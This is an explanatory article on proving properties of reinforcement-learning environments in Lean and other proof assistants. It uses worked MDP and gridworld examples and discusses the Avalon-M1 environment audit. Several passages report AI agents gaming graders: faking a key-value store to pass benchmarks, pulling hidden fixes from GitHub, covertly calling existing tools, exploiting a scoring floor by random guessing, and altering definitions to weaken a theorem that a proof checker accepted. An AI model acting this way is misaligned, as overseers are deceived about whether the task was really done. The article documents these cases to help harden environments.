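# Verifying reinforcement-learning environments with proof assistants: what machine-checked transitions and rewards guarantee

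## What an environment is, and what a proof assistant can check about it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses an action. A second program, the environment, computes what happens next and returns a number called the reward. This loop repeats until the episode ends, and the training procedure changes the agent so that it collects more reward next time. If the environment rewards the wrong behavior, the agent learns that behavior.

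Most environments are ordinary code, often Python, and their authors check them by running them. An author can also define the environment in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. The author can then try to prove a claim such as "no sequence of actions earns more than 20 points". The proof applies only to that definition, though, and the agent may well train on a different version of the environment.

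### The environment as a Markov decision process

At each step an environment takes the agent's action and returns the next state, an observation (whatever part of the state the agent sees), a reward, and whether the episode has ended. If the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the agent got there, the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used the standard finite form to prove in Lean that two classic learning algorithms converge. It is a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ):

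- S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions.
- P, the transition function, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s.
- r, the reward function, gives the reward r(s, a).
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. An episode with rewards R₁, R₂, R₃, … has the discounted return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, and the value v(s) of a policy is its average return over episodes that start in state s.

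Take a machine with two states and two actions, and let γ be 0.5.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | run | 10 | working with probability 0.6, broken with probability 0.4 |
| working | repair | 0 | working |
| broken | run | 0 | broken |
| broken | repair | −5 | working |

Consider the policy that runs the machine when it works and repairs it when it is broken. Its values satisfy two equations:

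v(working) = 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × v(working) + 0.4 × v(broken))

v(broken) = −5 + 0.5 × v(working)

The solution is v(working) = 15 and v(broken) = 2.5. A policy that never repairs gets 10/0.7, about 14.3, from a working machine, so repairing is slightly better.

### What a proof assistant checks

A file in a proof assistant holds definitions, theorem statements and proofs. In Lean, the reward function of the machine and one small fact about it look like this:

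```lean
inductive State where
  | working | broken
inductive Action where
  | run | repair

def reward : State → Action → Int
  | .working, .run    => 10
  | .working, .repair => 0
  | .broken,  .run    => 0
  | .broken,  .repair => -5

theorem reward_le_ten (s : State) (a : Action) : reward s a ≤ 10 := by
  cases s <;> cases a <;> decide
```

The theorem statement covers every state and every action. The proof, which follows the word `by`, splits the claim into its four cases and computes each one. If someone changes the 10 in the definition to 11, Lean rejects the proof.

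The commands that build a proof in Lean can be long, complex programs, but nobody has to trust them. They produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

With four cases, the theorem is hardly better than a test, but a proof becomes more useful when there are too many cases to test individually. A unit test runs the code on a few chosen inputs. Model checking automatically goes through every reachable state of one finite model, so a pass on a 5-by-5 grid doesn't show that a 6-by-6 grid is correct. A proof can cover every state and action at once, and grids of every size if the author states the theorem that way. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) describes a cryptographic hardware design that automated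 solvers had checked only for modulus 5, and a Lean proof then covered every positive modulus.

All of this depends on the kernel being correct. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative mathematics project in Lean, uses the term "soundness bug" for a kernel fault that lets someone prove a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reported the fix for another, which Ramana Kumar had discovered and which worked even against comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In September the Lean Language Reference's *Lean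 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove a false statement, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

The three September exploits require deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code, so they pose little risk to most users, such as a researcher proving something about her own gridworld. The risk is greater with an AI system that earns reward for getting proofs accepted. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. It also distinguishes two easily confused questions: whether a theorem has a valid proof, and what the theorem statement means. The kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

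### Four kinds of claim

The most basic property to prove about an environment is that its definition is well formed: in every state, for every action, the probabilities of the next states are non-negative and sum to one, and no step leads outside the state space. Zhang's Lean code builds the condition on probabilities into the definition of a transition matrix, so users must prove that a matrix satisfies it before they can apply the theorems. For the machine, the check is that 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The condition on the state space often needs no separate proof, since a function with return type `State` can only return a state, but it takes some work on a grid with walls and edges. Well-formedness matters because it allows general theorems to be applied. TorchLean's guide *Reinforcement Learning Stack*, for instance, lists dynamic-programming theorems that hold for every finite discounted MDP.

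An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Suppose the workshop has three spare parts, each repair uses one, and the rules forbid a repair when none are left. Then the stock always lies between 0 and 3. The proof only has to cover the starting state and one arbitrary permitted step. Induction then extends the result to episodes of any length, which testing a thousand episodes cannot do.

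Authors can also prove that the reward has some stated property, and the choice of property matters a great deal. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) audits a benchmark that compares five agents at assigning electric vehicles to charging stations in simulated Rabat and Tangier. One reward term, with weight 1.0, was meant to reflect the length of the detour. The code scaled the distance to between 0 and 1 for the neural network's input, then passed the scaled number to the reward function, which divided it by 10,000 as if it were in metres. This made the term about 10,000 times smaller than intended, but the simulation still ran to the end and produced plausible results.

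Proving that the detour term lies between 0 and 1 would not have caught this bug, because that is true of the broken code too. An attempt to prove that the longest detour counts at full weight would have failed, but only if the theorem covered the whole path from state to reward, since the reward function on its own was correct for an input in metres. The same audit found a penalty that the code applied at every time step instead of once per event. The natural theorem for that case is that the number of penalties equals the number of events.

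The most ambitious claim is a bound that holds for every policy. No reward in the machine example exceeds 10, so no return exceeds 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. To get a sharper bound, we assign V = 15 to the working state and V = 2.5 to the broken one, then compute the reward plus half the expected V of the next state for each row of the table. The results are 15 and 7.5 for a working machine and 1.25 and 2.5 for a broken one, and none exceeds the V of the state it starts from. So whatever the agent does, its reward plus the discounted V of the next state is on average at most the V of the current state. Applying this inequality over n steps leaves a V term with a factor of 0.5ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Hence no policy has an expected return above 15 from a working machine, including policies with memory and neural networks not yet trained. Testing cannot establish such a bound, because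 there are infinitely many policies to try.

### Three gaps that a proof leaves open

All these theorems are about the formal definition, which can fail to match three other things.

The specification gap is the difference between the definition as written and what its author intended. Suppose the author of the machine types 5 instead of −5, so that repairs earn money. The probabilities still sum to one, no reward exceeds 10, and the bound of 20 still holds, all with machine-checked proofs. The bound of 15 fails (the best policy now gets about 18.3), but this exposes the mistake only if the author derived 15 from the numbers she intended. If she had derived the bound from the mistyped definition, she would have proved a bound of 18.4 without noticing the error.

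The implementation gap is the difference between the Lean definition and the code that runs during training. In the Lean definition, the machine keeps working with probability 0.6. A Python version draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps it working if the number is below 0.4. Every theorem about the Lean definition is still true, but the agent trains on a machine that breaks down with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4.

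The modelling gap is the difference between the definition and the game, machine or part of the world it describes. A real machine becomes more likely to break as it ages, but a model with two states cannot record its age. The Python code can therefore match the Lean definition exactly while both describe the machine incorrectly.

A proof about the definition closes none of these gaps by itself. Software engineers have identified much the same gaps. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on the fly, without storing anything. There was a specification gap, because nobody had written down that a store must store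 what clients give it, and a modelling gap, because real values, unlike the benchmark's, are not predictable. A proof that the program met its written requirements under the benchmark's conditions would still have succeeded.

Software verification researchers are more optimistic about implementation. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), verification does establish that a program meets its specification, and Krentsel and colleagues likewise hold that a sound proof can guarantee that a program meets fixed requirements in a fixed model. But both claims concern proofs about the program itself. For environments, the proof is usually about a Lean definition, while a separate Python program trains the agent. The proof then doesn't show that the Python program meets the specification unless someone proves that it agrees with the Lean definition, or the definition itself is run instead.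 George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, describe the same problem in neural networks, where people often analyse one object and execute another.

Even a proof about the program itself does not rule out errors in the specification or the compiler. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct in SPARK, a language built for verification. One component, an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, did not match the published standard. No proof could detect this defect, because the proof checked the code only against the agent's own specification. The proofs also covered the source code, not the executable that an unverified compiler produced from it.

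### What goes wrong in practice: the Avalon-M1 audit

Verifying environments is useful in practice because they contain many mistakes. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks in total. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Every one to three days they extracted records of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and searched them for warning signs: more than one final result in a session, rewards that were not finite numbers, commands that read the grader's files, and many sessions with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the submissions from the three best sessions in each environment to see what they did. They first found many kinds of fault through these checks rather than in code review.

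The table lists their kinds of fault and, for each, the number of environments in which they merged at least one fix. The kinds overlap, so adding the numbers would count some environments more than once. The last column gives a judgement of whether a formal definition, with a sensible theorem about it, would have exposed the fault.

| Kind of fault | Environments | Could a formal definition have exposed it? |
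|---|---|---|
| Environment grades repeat submissions again | 48 | Yes: no reward after the end |
| Ungraded input ends the episode | 24 | Yes: an episode ends only with a grade |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Yes: a bound for trivial policies |
| Poor reward design, e.g. reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 | Yes, once someone states the property |
| Reference answer leaks into feedback | 60 | In part: only through channels in the definition |
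| Misgrading and broken tasks | 34 | In part: unit slips and impossible tasks, not wrong answer keys |
| Agents race on shared files and graders | 24 | In part: only if the definition covers simultaneous actions |
| Faulty task lists, e.g. empty prompts | 3 | In part |
| Submission contains a table of answers | 2 | In part: only if the definition covers how test cases arise |
| Crashes, stalls and memory limits | 49 | No |
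| Hidden results, honest work blocked | 23 | Mostly no |
| Submission secretly calls an existing tool | 15 | No |
| Solution recoverable from files, history or network | 14 | No |
| Failures of a language model used as grader | 11 | No |

The faults marked "yes" are logical errors in an environment's rules. One environment asked for a program that sorts cryptographic test cases into valid and invalid, and scored it by multiplying its pass rates on the two kinds of case. Its author had evidently considered lazy answers, because always answering "valid" scores 1 × 0 = 0. But a program that ignores the case and answers "valid" with probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which reaches 0.25 at q = 0.5. In simulation, a program guessing at q = 0.5 would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but honest reference implementation. Zarov and colleagues' remedies for such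 floors include Youden's J, the sum of the two pass rates minus one. Under it, random guessing has an expected score of q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0 for every q, which takes two lines to prove. Proving only that constant answers score zero would not have exposed the fault, because that was also true of the faulty score.

A proof assistant can catch leaks of the reference answer, the most widespread fault, only if the formal model includes the channel through which the answer escapes. The property to prove is that if two tasks differ only in their hidden answer, submissions with the same score get the same feedback. SWE-rebench V2, a set of programming tasks, violated this property by naming every hidden test after each failed submission, and a definition that included the feedback text would have revealed the violation. But answers also escaped through exception messages and metadata, which belong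 to the running code. If an author leaves these out of the formal model, the proof will succeed even though the environment still leaks answers.

The faults marked "no" arise from the operating system, the network or the agent's own knowledge. One task asked for a Redis server, a kind of database, written in Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that started a Python server. The isolation layer meant to prevent this had never worked, and the grader ran without it and gave no warning. In another environment, OpenSWE, the team removed the upstream fixes from the version history, but in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit, agents fetched the code from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A definition of these tasks as states and actions would not have included GitHub or Python.

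Other projects have defects like those Zarov and colleagues counted. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites, among other audits, one that found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks open to cheating. These counts don't measure harm, however. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) deliberately put defects back into verified synthetic websites and found that a defect's frequency was a poor guide to how much it damaged learning. A rare fault that makes a task impossible can matter more than a common one. This is somewhat encouraging for formal methods, because an environment's author can prove that some policy can complete the task.

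One of the faulty graders in the Avalon-M1 audit was a proof checker. It compared only the definitions' types with those of the originals, so an agent could rewrite the definitions' bodies and change the meaning of the theorem it had to prove without changing the theorem's wording.

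## A gridworld defined and proved in Lean

A gridworld is a standard textbook reinforcement-learning environment in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a rectangular grid and tries to reach a goal cell. TorchLean, George and colleagues' Lean library for neural networks, contains a gridworld with a few machine-checked theorems about it. The gridworld's definition is small enough that we can deliberately introduce mistakes into it and work out which theorems become false.

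### The definition

In TorchLean's *GridWorld (Lean-native finite RL environment)*, a state is a pair (row, column), and the four actions are up, down, left and right. Rows count from the top, so moving up lowers the row number. A move that would take the agent off the grid is clamped, so the agent stays where it is. A step that lands on the goal earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode, and any other step earns −1, so the agent does best by reaching the goal quickly. The user chooses the grid's height and width, the start and goal cells, and the discount factor.

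The general form of an environment comes from TorchLean's *Reinforcement-Learning Environments*. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```lean
structure StepResult (State Reward : Type) where
  state      : State
  reward     : Reward
  terminated : Bool
  truncated  : Bool

structure Env (State Action Observation Reward : Type) where
  initialState : State
  observe      : State → Observation
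  step         : State → Action → StepResult State Reward
```

The flag `terminated` means that the task itself is over, while `truncated` means that a time limit cut the episode short. The design follows Gymnasium, the usual Python interface for environments, except that it handles state differently. A Python environment typically keeps its state inside an object and overwrites it at every step. In Lean, `step` is a mathematical function that takes the old state and returns the new one, so a theorem can cover every state and action regardless of what happened earlier.

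In outline, the gridworld's step function is:

```lean
def step (gw : GridWorld width height) (s : State width height)
    (a : Action) : StepResult (State width height) ℝ :=
  let next := nextState s a
  if next = gw.goal then
    { state := next, reward := 0, terminated := true, truncated := false }
  else
    { state := next, reward := -1, terminated := false, truncated := false }
```

### A value by hand

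In a grid of three rows and three columns, the agent starts at (0, 0), the goal is at (2, 2), and the discount factor is 0.9. The goal is two rows down and two columns to the right, so the agent needs four steps. A direct route earns rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, for a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71.

No policy can do better. A single step changes the distance to the goal by at most one, so the agent cannot reach the goal in the first three steps, and each gives a reward of −1. No later reward is positive.

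We can also get this number by working backwards from the goal, using the formula r + γ × (1 − done) × bootstrap from TorchLean's *Core Reinforcement-Learning Definitions*. Here "done" is 1 if the step ended the episode, and "bootstrap" is the value of the next state. One step from the goal, the reward is 0 and the episode ends, so the value is 0. Two steps away it is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, three steps away −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and four steps away −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. In general, the value at distance d is −10 × (1 − 0.9^(d−1)), and an agent that never arrives gets −10.

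### What Lean has checked

TorchLean's *GridWorld proof layer* describes its theorems as deliberately lightweight. They are meant to let people prove things about learning algorithms without going back to the environment's definition each time.

One theorem states that after any step the new row number is less than the height and the new column number is less than the width. The step function's return type already guarantees this, as it did for the machine. A row has type `Fin height`, the type of natural numbers below the height, and each value of that type carries a proof of the bound. The theorem would also hold for a step function that always sent the agent to the top left corner, so it doesn't check the clamping. Lean checks the bounds earlier, when the author writes the clamp and has to supply a proof that the result is in range.

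The next theorems state that every reward is at least −1 and at most 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy's return therefore lies between −10 and 0.

The third result concerns a second form of the gridworld, an MDP with transition probabilities, which TorchLean includes because most reinforcement learning theory deals with random transitions. TorchLean numbers the cells row by row, so cell (1, 2) of the small grid is number 1 × 3 + 2 = 5. It replaces each move with a list of nine probabilities, with 1 for the cell where the agent lands and 0 for the other eight. In TorchLean's *Finite Stochastic Discounted MDPs*, an MDP is valid if its transition probabilities are well formed and its discount factor is in the usual range. The proof shows that the probabilities are well formed but assumes that the discount factor is in range, because the user picks it. This definition of validity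 is weak because it puts no condition on the rewards, the goal or the end of the episode.

The last two theorems state that the form with probabilities agrees with the deterministic one, which uses the types in TorchLean's *Finite Discounted MDPs*. The first theorem states that, for any function V assigning a number to each cell, the average of V over the list of probabilities equals V at the cell where the deterministic move lands, because all the other terms are zero. The second extends this to the whole one-step backup, including the reward and the discount. These theorems are useful because they would become false if someone changed the moves in one form and forgot the other.

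### Breaking the definition on purpose

Proofs often stop compiling after an edit even though the theorem is still true, because they rely on details of the old definition. The author, or an AI system, then repairs the proof and carries on. So the table below counts a mistake as exposed only if Lean rejects the definition itself or a theorem becomes false. The last column gives the best possible return from the start of the small grid, which should be −2.71.

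| Change to the definition | Exposed? | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| No clamp: the next row is simply row + 1 | Yes: Lean rejects the definition | none |
| Wraparound: leaving one edge leads to the opposite edge | No | −1 |
| Reward of +1 at the goal | Yes: the upper bound on rewards is false | −1.98 |
| Rewards exchanged: −1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | No | 0 |
| Up and down swapped | No | −2.71 |
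| Goal at (1, 1) instead of (2, 2) | No | −1 |
| No termination at the goal | No | −2.71 |

The first two rows show the same mistake. If the author computes row + 1 as an ordinary number, Lean requires a proof that it is less than the height, and no such proof exists for the last row. But Lean also has addition on `Fin 3`, which wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. If the author uses that, every theorem still holds, but the grid's opposite edges are joined and the goal is only two steps from the start (up, then left). At the top edge, an author who forgot to clamp would get the right behavior by luck, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 = 0.

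The reward bound does catch the +1, but that reward isn't obviously a mistake. The gridworld in OpenEnv, another collection of environments, gives +1 at the goal and −0.1 for an ordinary step, which is a sensible task. Exchanging the Lean gridworld's goal and step rewards is much worse, because the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. The theorem doesn't catch this error, because all the rewards stay between −1 and 0.

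Swapping up and down makes no difference to an agent that learns from scratch, because it learns to choose the other action and its best return is unchanged. The swap matters when someone relies on the action numbers, for example by writing a policy by hand or moving a trained policy to a robot. TorchLean's *GridWorld Widgets* can draw a policy as arrows and a path as numbered cells inside the Lean editor. After the swap, a well-trained agent's arrows would point up while its path ran down, which a person would probably notice at once.

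The misplaced goal is a different problem, because all the theorems begin with "for every GridWorld" and the user supplies the goal. The theorems therefore hold for every goal cell, including the wrong one. More theorems of this form would not help, because the mistake is in one particular gridworld. The easiest check is again to look at the widgets, which highlight the start and the goal.

Whether missing termination does harm depends on where the goal is. The step function above lets the agent move on from the goal as it would from any other cell. With the goal in a corner, the agent can push against the wall to stay there and collect 0 at each step, so the best return stays at −2.71 and the only effect is that episodes run until the time limit. With the goal in the center, the agent has to step off it for −1 before it can step back on for 0. Without termination, the best return from (0,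 0) therefore drops from −1 to −1/(1 − 0.81), about −5.26.

Mistakes can also combine. With +1 at a corner goal and no termination, the agent can stay in the corner and earn 1 per step forever, which raises its best return to −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. This resembles the repeat grading in the Avalon-M1 environments. The general theorems about environments in TorchLean's *RL Environment Proofs* don't rule this out. One of them shows that a recorded run contains exactly one transition per action, so a run continues past the end of the episode if actions remain in the list. The `terminated` flag records that the episode is over, and whoever uses the environment has to act on it.

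### Invariants over whole episodes

GridWorld's own theorems each cover a single step. For claims about whole episodes, TorchLean provides a structure called `SafeEnv`. It adds four fields to an environment:

```lean
structure SafeEnv (State Action Observation Reward : Type) where
  toEnv     : Env State Action Observation Reward
  Invariant : State → Prop
  ActionOk  : State → Action → Prop
  init_safe : Invariant toEnv.initialState
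  step_safe : ∀ s a, Invariant s → ActionOk s a →
                Invariant (toEnv.step s a).state
```

`Invariant` describes which states the author considers safe, and `ActionOk` describes which actions she permits in each state. The last two fields are proofs that the starting state is safe and that a permitted action never leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The author must supply both proofs to build a `SafeEnv`.

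Suppose the bottom row of the small grid is dangerous. The invariant is that the agent's row is 0 or 1. The author permits every action except moving down from row 1. The start (0, 0) is safe, and every permitted action preserves the invariant. Left and right do not change the row, up lowers the row number or leaves it at 0, and down is allowed only from row 0 and leads to row 1.

TorchLean then proves, once and for all environments, that the agent stays safe along any valid path, meaning a list of actions each of which is permitted in the state where the agent takes it. The proof is by induction on the number of actions:

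- With no actions, the final state is the starting state, which is safe by assumption.
- Suppose the claim holds for all valid paths of n actions, from any safe state. Take a valid path of n + 1 actions from a safe state s. Its first action is permitted in s, so `step_safe` shows that the next state s₁ is safe. The other n actions form a valid path from s₁, and by the supposition they end in a safe state.

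The induction hypothesis has to cover every safe starting state, because the proof applies it at s₁, not s. The theorem is stated for the final state, but it also covers every state along the way, since any initial part of a valid path is itself a valid path. TorchLean also proves the version for every state along the path.

This small invariant is more sensitive to mistakes than GridWorld's own theorems. If up and down are swapped, "up" from row 1 is still permitted but now leads to row 2, so the proof of `step_safe` fails. If the grid wraps around, "up" from row 0 leads to row 2, and the proof also fails. The invariant catches both mistakes because it connects an action's name to a place on the grid, which theorems about reward ranges or probabilities don't do.

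The guarantee covers only permitted actions. The `step` function accepts any action, so an agent that moves down from row 1 ends up in the bottom row. Other code has to block forbidden actions during training. TorchLean compares `SafeEnv` to the safety wrappers that practitioners put around an environment to do this, but the proof doesn't show that such a wrapper is in place.

### Theorems that demand nothing

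A theorem is vacuous if it is true only because its assumptions are never met or because its conclusion demands nothing. `SafeEnv` allows both.

An author could define `ActionOk` to be false for every action. The proof of `step_safe` is then trivial, because it assumes that an action is permitted, and none is. The only valid path is the empty one, so the theorem about all valid paths establishes only that the starting state is safe. Alternatively, the author could define `Invariant` to be true of every state. Both proofs are then one word long, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will always be in some state. Lean accepts both versions, so a reader who sees only that the environment has type `SafeEnv` cannot tell whether its safety guarantee is meaningful.

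A subtler trick is to permit an action exactly when the next state is safe, which makes `step_safe` true for any invariant. The theorem is not quite vacuous, since a wrapper that looks one step ahead and blocks unsafe moves is a reasonable design, but it adds very little to the wrapper's definition. There may also be safe states in which the wrapper blocks every action. For example, if "safe" is carelessly defined as not having crashed, a car speeding toward a wall counts as safe even when no action can prevent the crash.

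Three extra theorems would rule out most of this:

- Some state violates the invariant.
- Every safe state where the episode is still running has at least one permitted action.
- Some valid path leads from the start to the goal.

In the example with the dangerous bottom row, the first two are true and the third is false, because the goal at (2, 2) is in that row. The `SafeEnv` is correct and its invariant is meaningful, but an agent that obeys the invariant can never complete the task.

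A library can also exclude trivial theorems by requiring a fixed form. TorchLean does this elsewhere, for the rules that compute the derivatives of neural-network operations. According to its *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, a theorem can be added to the register of proved derivatives only if it relates the stored rule to the operation's true derivative, so nobody can register the statement that the rule equals itself. This works because everyone agrees on what a derivative is. No comparable definition of "safe" would suit every environment, so someone still has to read what the author wrote under `Invariant` and `ActionOk`.

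Some vacuous cases are harmless. GridWorld's theorems cover grids of every height, including 0, but it doesn't matter if a theorem is vacuous at height 0, because a gridworld with no cell to start from can't exist.

### Theorems that would have exposed the mistakes

Six of the seven changes in the earlier table compile, and only one of those six makes a GridWorld theorem false. A few quite modest statements about the small grid would do much better:

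- **Route:** from the start, the actions down, down, right, right earn −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the episode ends on the fourth step and not before.
- **Edge:** moving up from (0, 0) leaves the agent at (0, 0).
- **Distance:** the earliest step on which an episode can end is the fourth.
- **Value:** the best possible return from the start is −2.71.

| Mistake | Route | Edge | Distance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
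| Wraparound | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward of +1 at the goal | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rewards exchanged | yes | no | no | yes |
| Up and down swapped | yes | yes | no | no |
| Goal at (1, 1) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No termination | yes | no | yes | no |

Together, the first two statements expose all six mistakes, though they are hardly more than unit tests. (A complete check of the clamping would also need the other three edges.) For an environment this small, a worked example that the author wrote down in advance is more useful than a general theorem about ranges. The value theorem does not detect two of the mistakes, even though it takes much more effort to prove because it covers every policy.

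The distance theorem gains the most from a proof assistant because it has a general version. From any cell other than the goal, the minimum number of steps to end the episode is the row distance plus the column distance from the agent to the goal. The proof must show that some action always brings the agent one cell closer and that no action brings it more than one cell closer. Proving the theorem would rule out accidental walls, a goal that never ends the episode, and wraparound on grids of every size that matters.

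Even so, the general version allows any goal cell, so it cannot reveal a misplaced goal. To catch that mistake, the author has to state the distance she expects in her own gridworld. Even this check may miss it, because on a 5-by-5 grid with the start in a corner, five different cells are four steps away.

These statements, like the bound on the machine's return, expose a mistake only if the author derives them from the task she intended rather than from the faulty definition.

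### The gridworld the agent trains on

TorchLean's *PPO on Lean-native GridWorld (Executable Demo + Formal Model)* contains two gridworlds. One uses the definition above, with real numbers, and comes with the proof that its probabilities are valid. The other has its own transition function with different rewards, and TorchLean trains an agent on that one using PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. The documentation describes this difference and notes that the training loop does not use the proof directly.

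The second version was written because, with a reward of −1 until the goal, an untrained agent moving at random seldom found the goal in short runs, so almost every step looked equally bad. The new rewards give the agent credit for getting closer to the goal and a small penalty for wasting steps. This leaves an implementation gap between the two versions even though both are written in Lean, and the bound of 0 on rewards does not apply to the version that gives credit.

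According to the documentation, the new reward keeps the same goal-reaching task, which could be proved for suitable rewards. Let Φ(s) be minus the distance from s to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Over an episode that reaches the goal, the discounted extra terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(start), which is 4 in the small grid. For an agent that never arrives, the total approaches the same 4. Every policy's return therefore rises by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. But the agent gets much quicker feedback, since its first step towards the goal earns 0.3 and bumping into the wall earns −0.6. None of the GridWorld theorems shows that TorchLean's own reward has this form, and a penalty for dithering could well give it a different one.

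Part of the gap exists because the theorems use real numbers while the training program uses floating-point numbers. George and colleagues point out that Lean's kernel cannot reason about the built-in floating-point types. For neural networks, they write each definition once and leave the type of number open, so that the proofs can use real numbers and the program can use floating-point ones. The same approach would work here, since TorchLean already leaves the type of number open in its deterministic MDPs. If the gridworld had a single step function of this kind, changing the rewards for training would also change the definition used in the theorems, and the reward bound would have to be proved again or dropped.

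## Verified solvers for Markov decision processes

Besides checking safety, an environment's author may want to know the most reward any agent could earn in it. A solver for Markov decision processes (MDPs) computes this number and a policy that achieves it or comes close. Several groups have used proof assistants to prove such solvers correct for every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, so an author can apply their theorems once she has written her environment as such an MDP.

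### The Bellman optimality operator

Let V assign a number to each state, as a guess at the best return from there. The Bellman optimality operator L turns V into a new guess by looking one step ahead and choosing the best action:

(LV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

For the machine that breaks and can be repaired, with γ = 0.5, this gives:

(LV)(working) = max( 10 + 0.3 × V(working) + 0.2 × V(broken), 0.5 × V(working) )

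(LV)(broken) = max( 0.5 × V(broken), −5 + 0.5 × V(working) )

Value iteration, the simplest solver, starts from any guess and applies L repeatedly. Starting from zero, it approaches the best returns of 15 and 2.5:

| Applications of L | V(working) | V(broken) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 14.47 | 1.95 | 0.55 |
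| 5 | 14.73 | 2.24 | 0.27 |

The error at least halves each time because L is a contraction. Take two guesses V and W that differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed state and action, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between V and W, which is at most γd. Since no action's total changes by more than γd, the largest total doesn't either, so LV and LW differ by at most γd. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, exactly one V\* satisfies LV\* = V\*, and value iteration converges to it from any start.

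This argument works only if γ is below 1. With γ = 1, two guesses that differ by 100 in every state still differ by 100 after any number of steps. The machine would also have no finite best return, because it can keep earning money forever.

A guess V that is only roughly a fixed point of L still gives a bound, however the guess was found. Suppose LV exceeds V by at most δ in every state, and let c = δ/(1 − γ). Adding c to every value of V adds γc to every value of LV, so L(V + c) ≤ V + δ + γc = V + c. The same inequality gave the machine's bound of 15 earlier, and here it shows that no policy can earn more than V + c. For example, the guess V = (14, 2) gives LV = (14.6, 2), so δ = 0.6 and c = 1.2. Hence no policy earns more than 15.2 from a working machine or 3.2 from a broken one.

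### Which policies the theorems cover

In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) proved in Coq that value iteration converges to the best return. They also verified policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's value and improving the policy. To prove that no policy beats V\*, they let V be the value of any policy. Choosing the best action for one step and then following that policy does at least as well, so V ≤ LV. Since L preserves order and is a contraction, V ≤ V\*.

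For infinite episodes, the theorem covers only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It doesn't cover agents that choose actions at random or use earlier observations, as many trained agents do.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, removed this restriction in Isabelle. They proved that for any policy, including one that uses randomness and memory, and any starting state, some policy that depends only on the current state and step number produces each state-action pair with the same probability at every step. The two policies therefore have the same expected return, so memory gives no advantage. An agent that sees only part of the state may be unable to reach the bound, but it can't exceed it either, because choosing actions from past observations is one way of choosing them from history.

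Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also describe earlier Isabelle work by Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), who proved that value and policy iteration solve finite MDPs optimally but did not produce executable programs. Chevallier and Fleuriot, like Vajjha and colleagues, defined a policy's value as the sum of the expected rewards at each step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz started from the textbook definition, which is based on infinite sequences of states and actions, and proved that the two definitions are equivalent. This makes it easier for readers to accept that the theorem is about the return they have in mind.

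### A gap in a textbook proof

One algorithm that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified is Gauss-Seidel value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes all the new values from the old ones, while the Gauss-Seidel version goes through the states in order and uses each new value immediately. If it updates the working state first, the machine's values after two rounds are 13 and 1.5, compared with 13 and 0 for the ordinary version.

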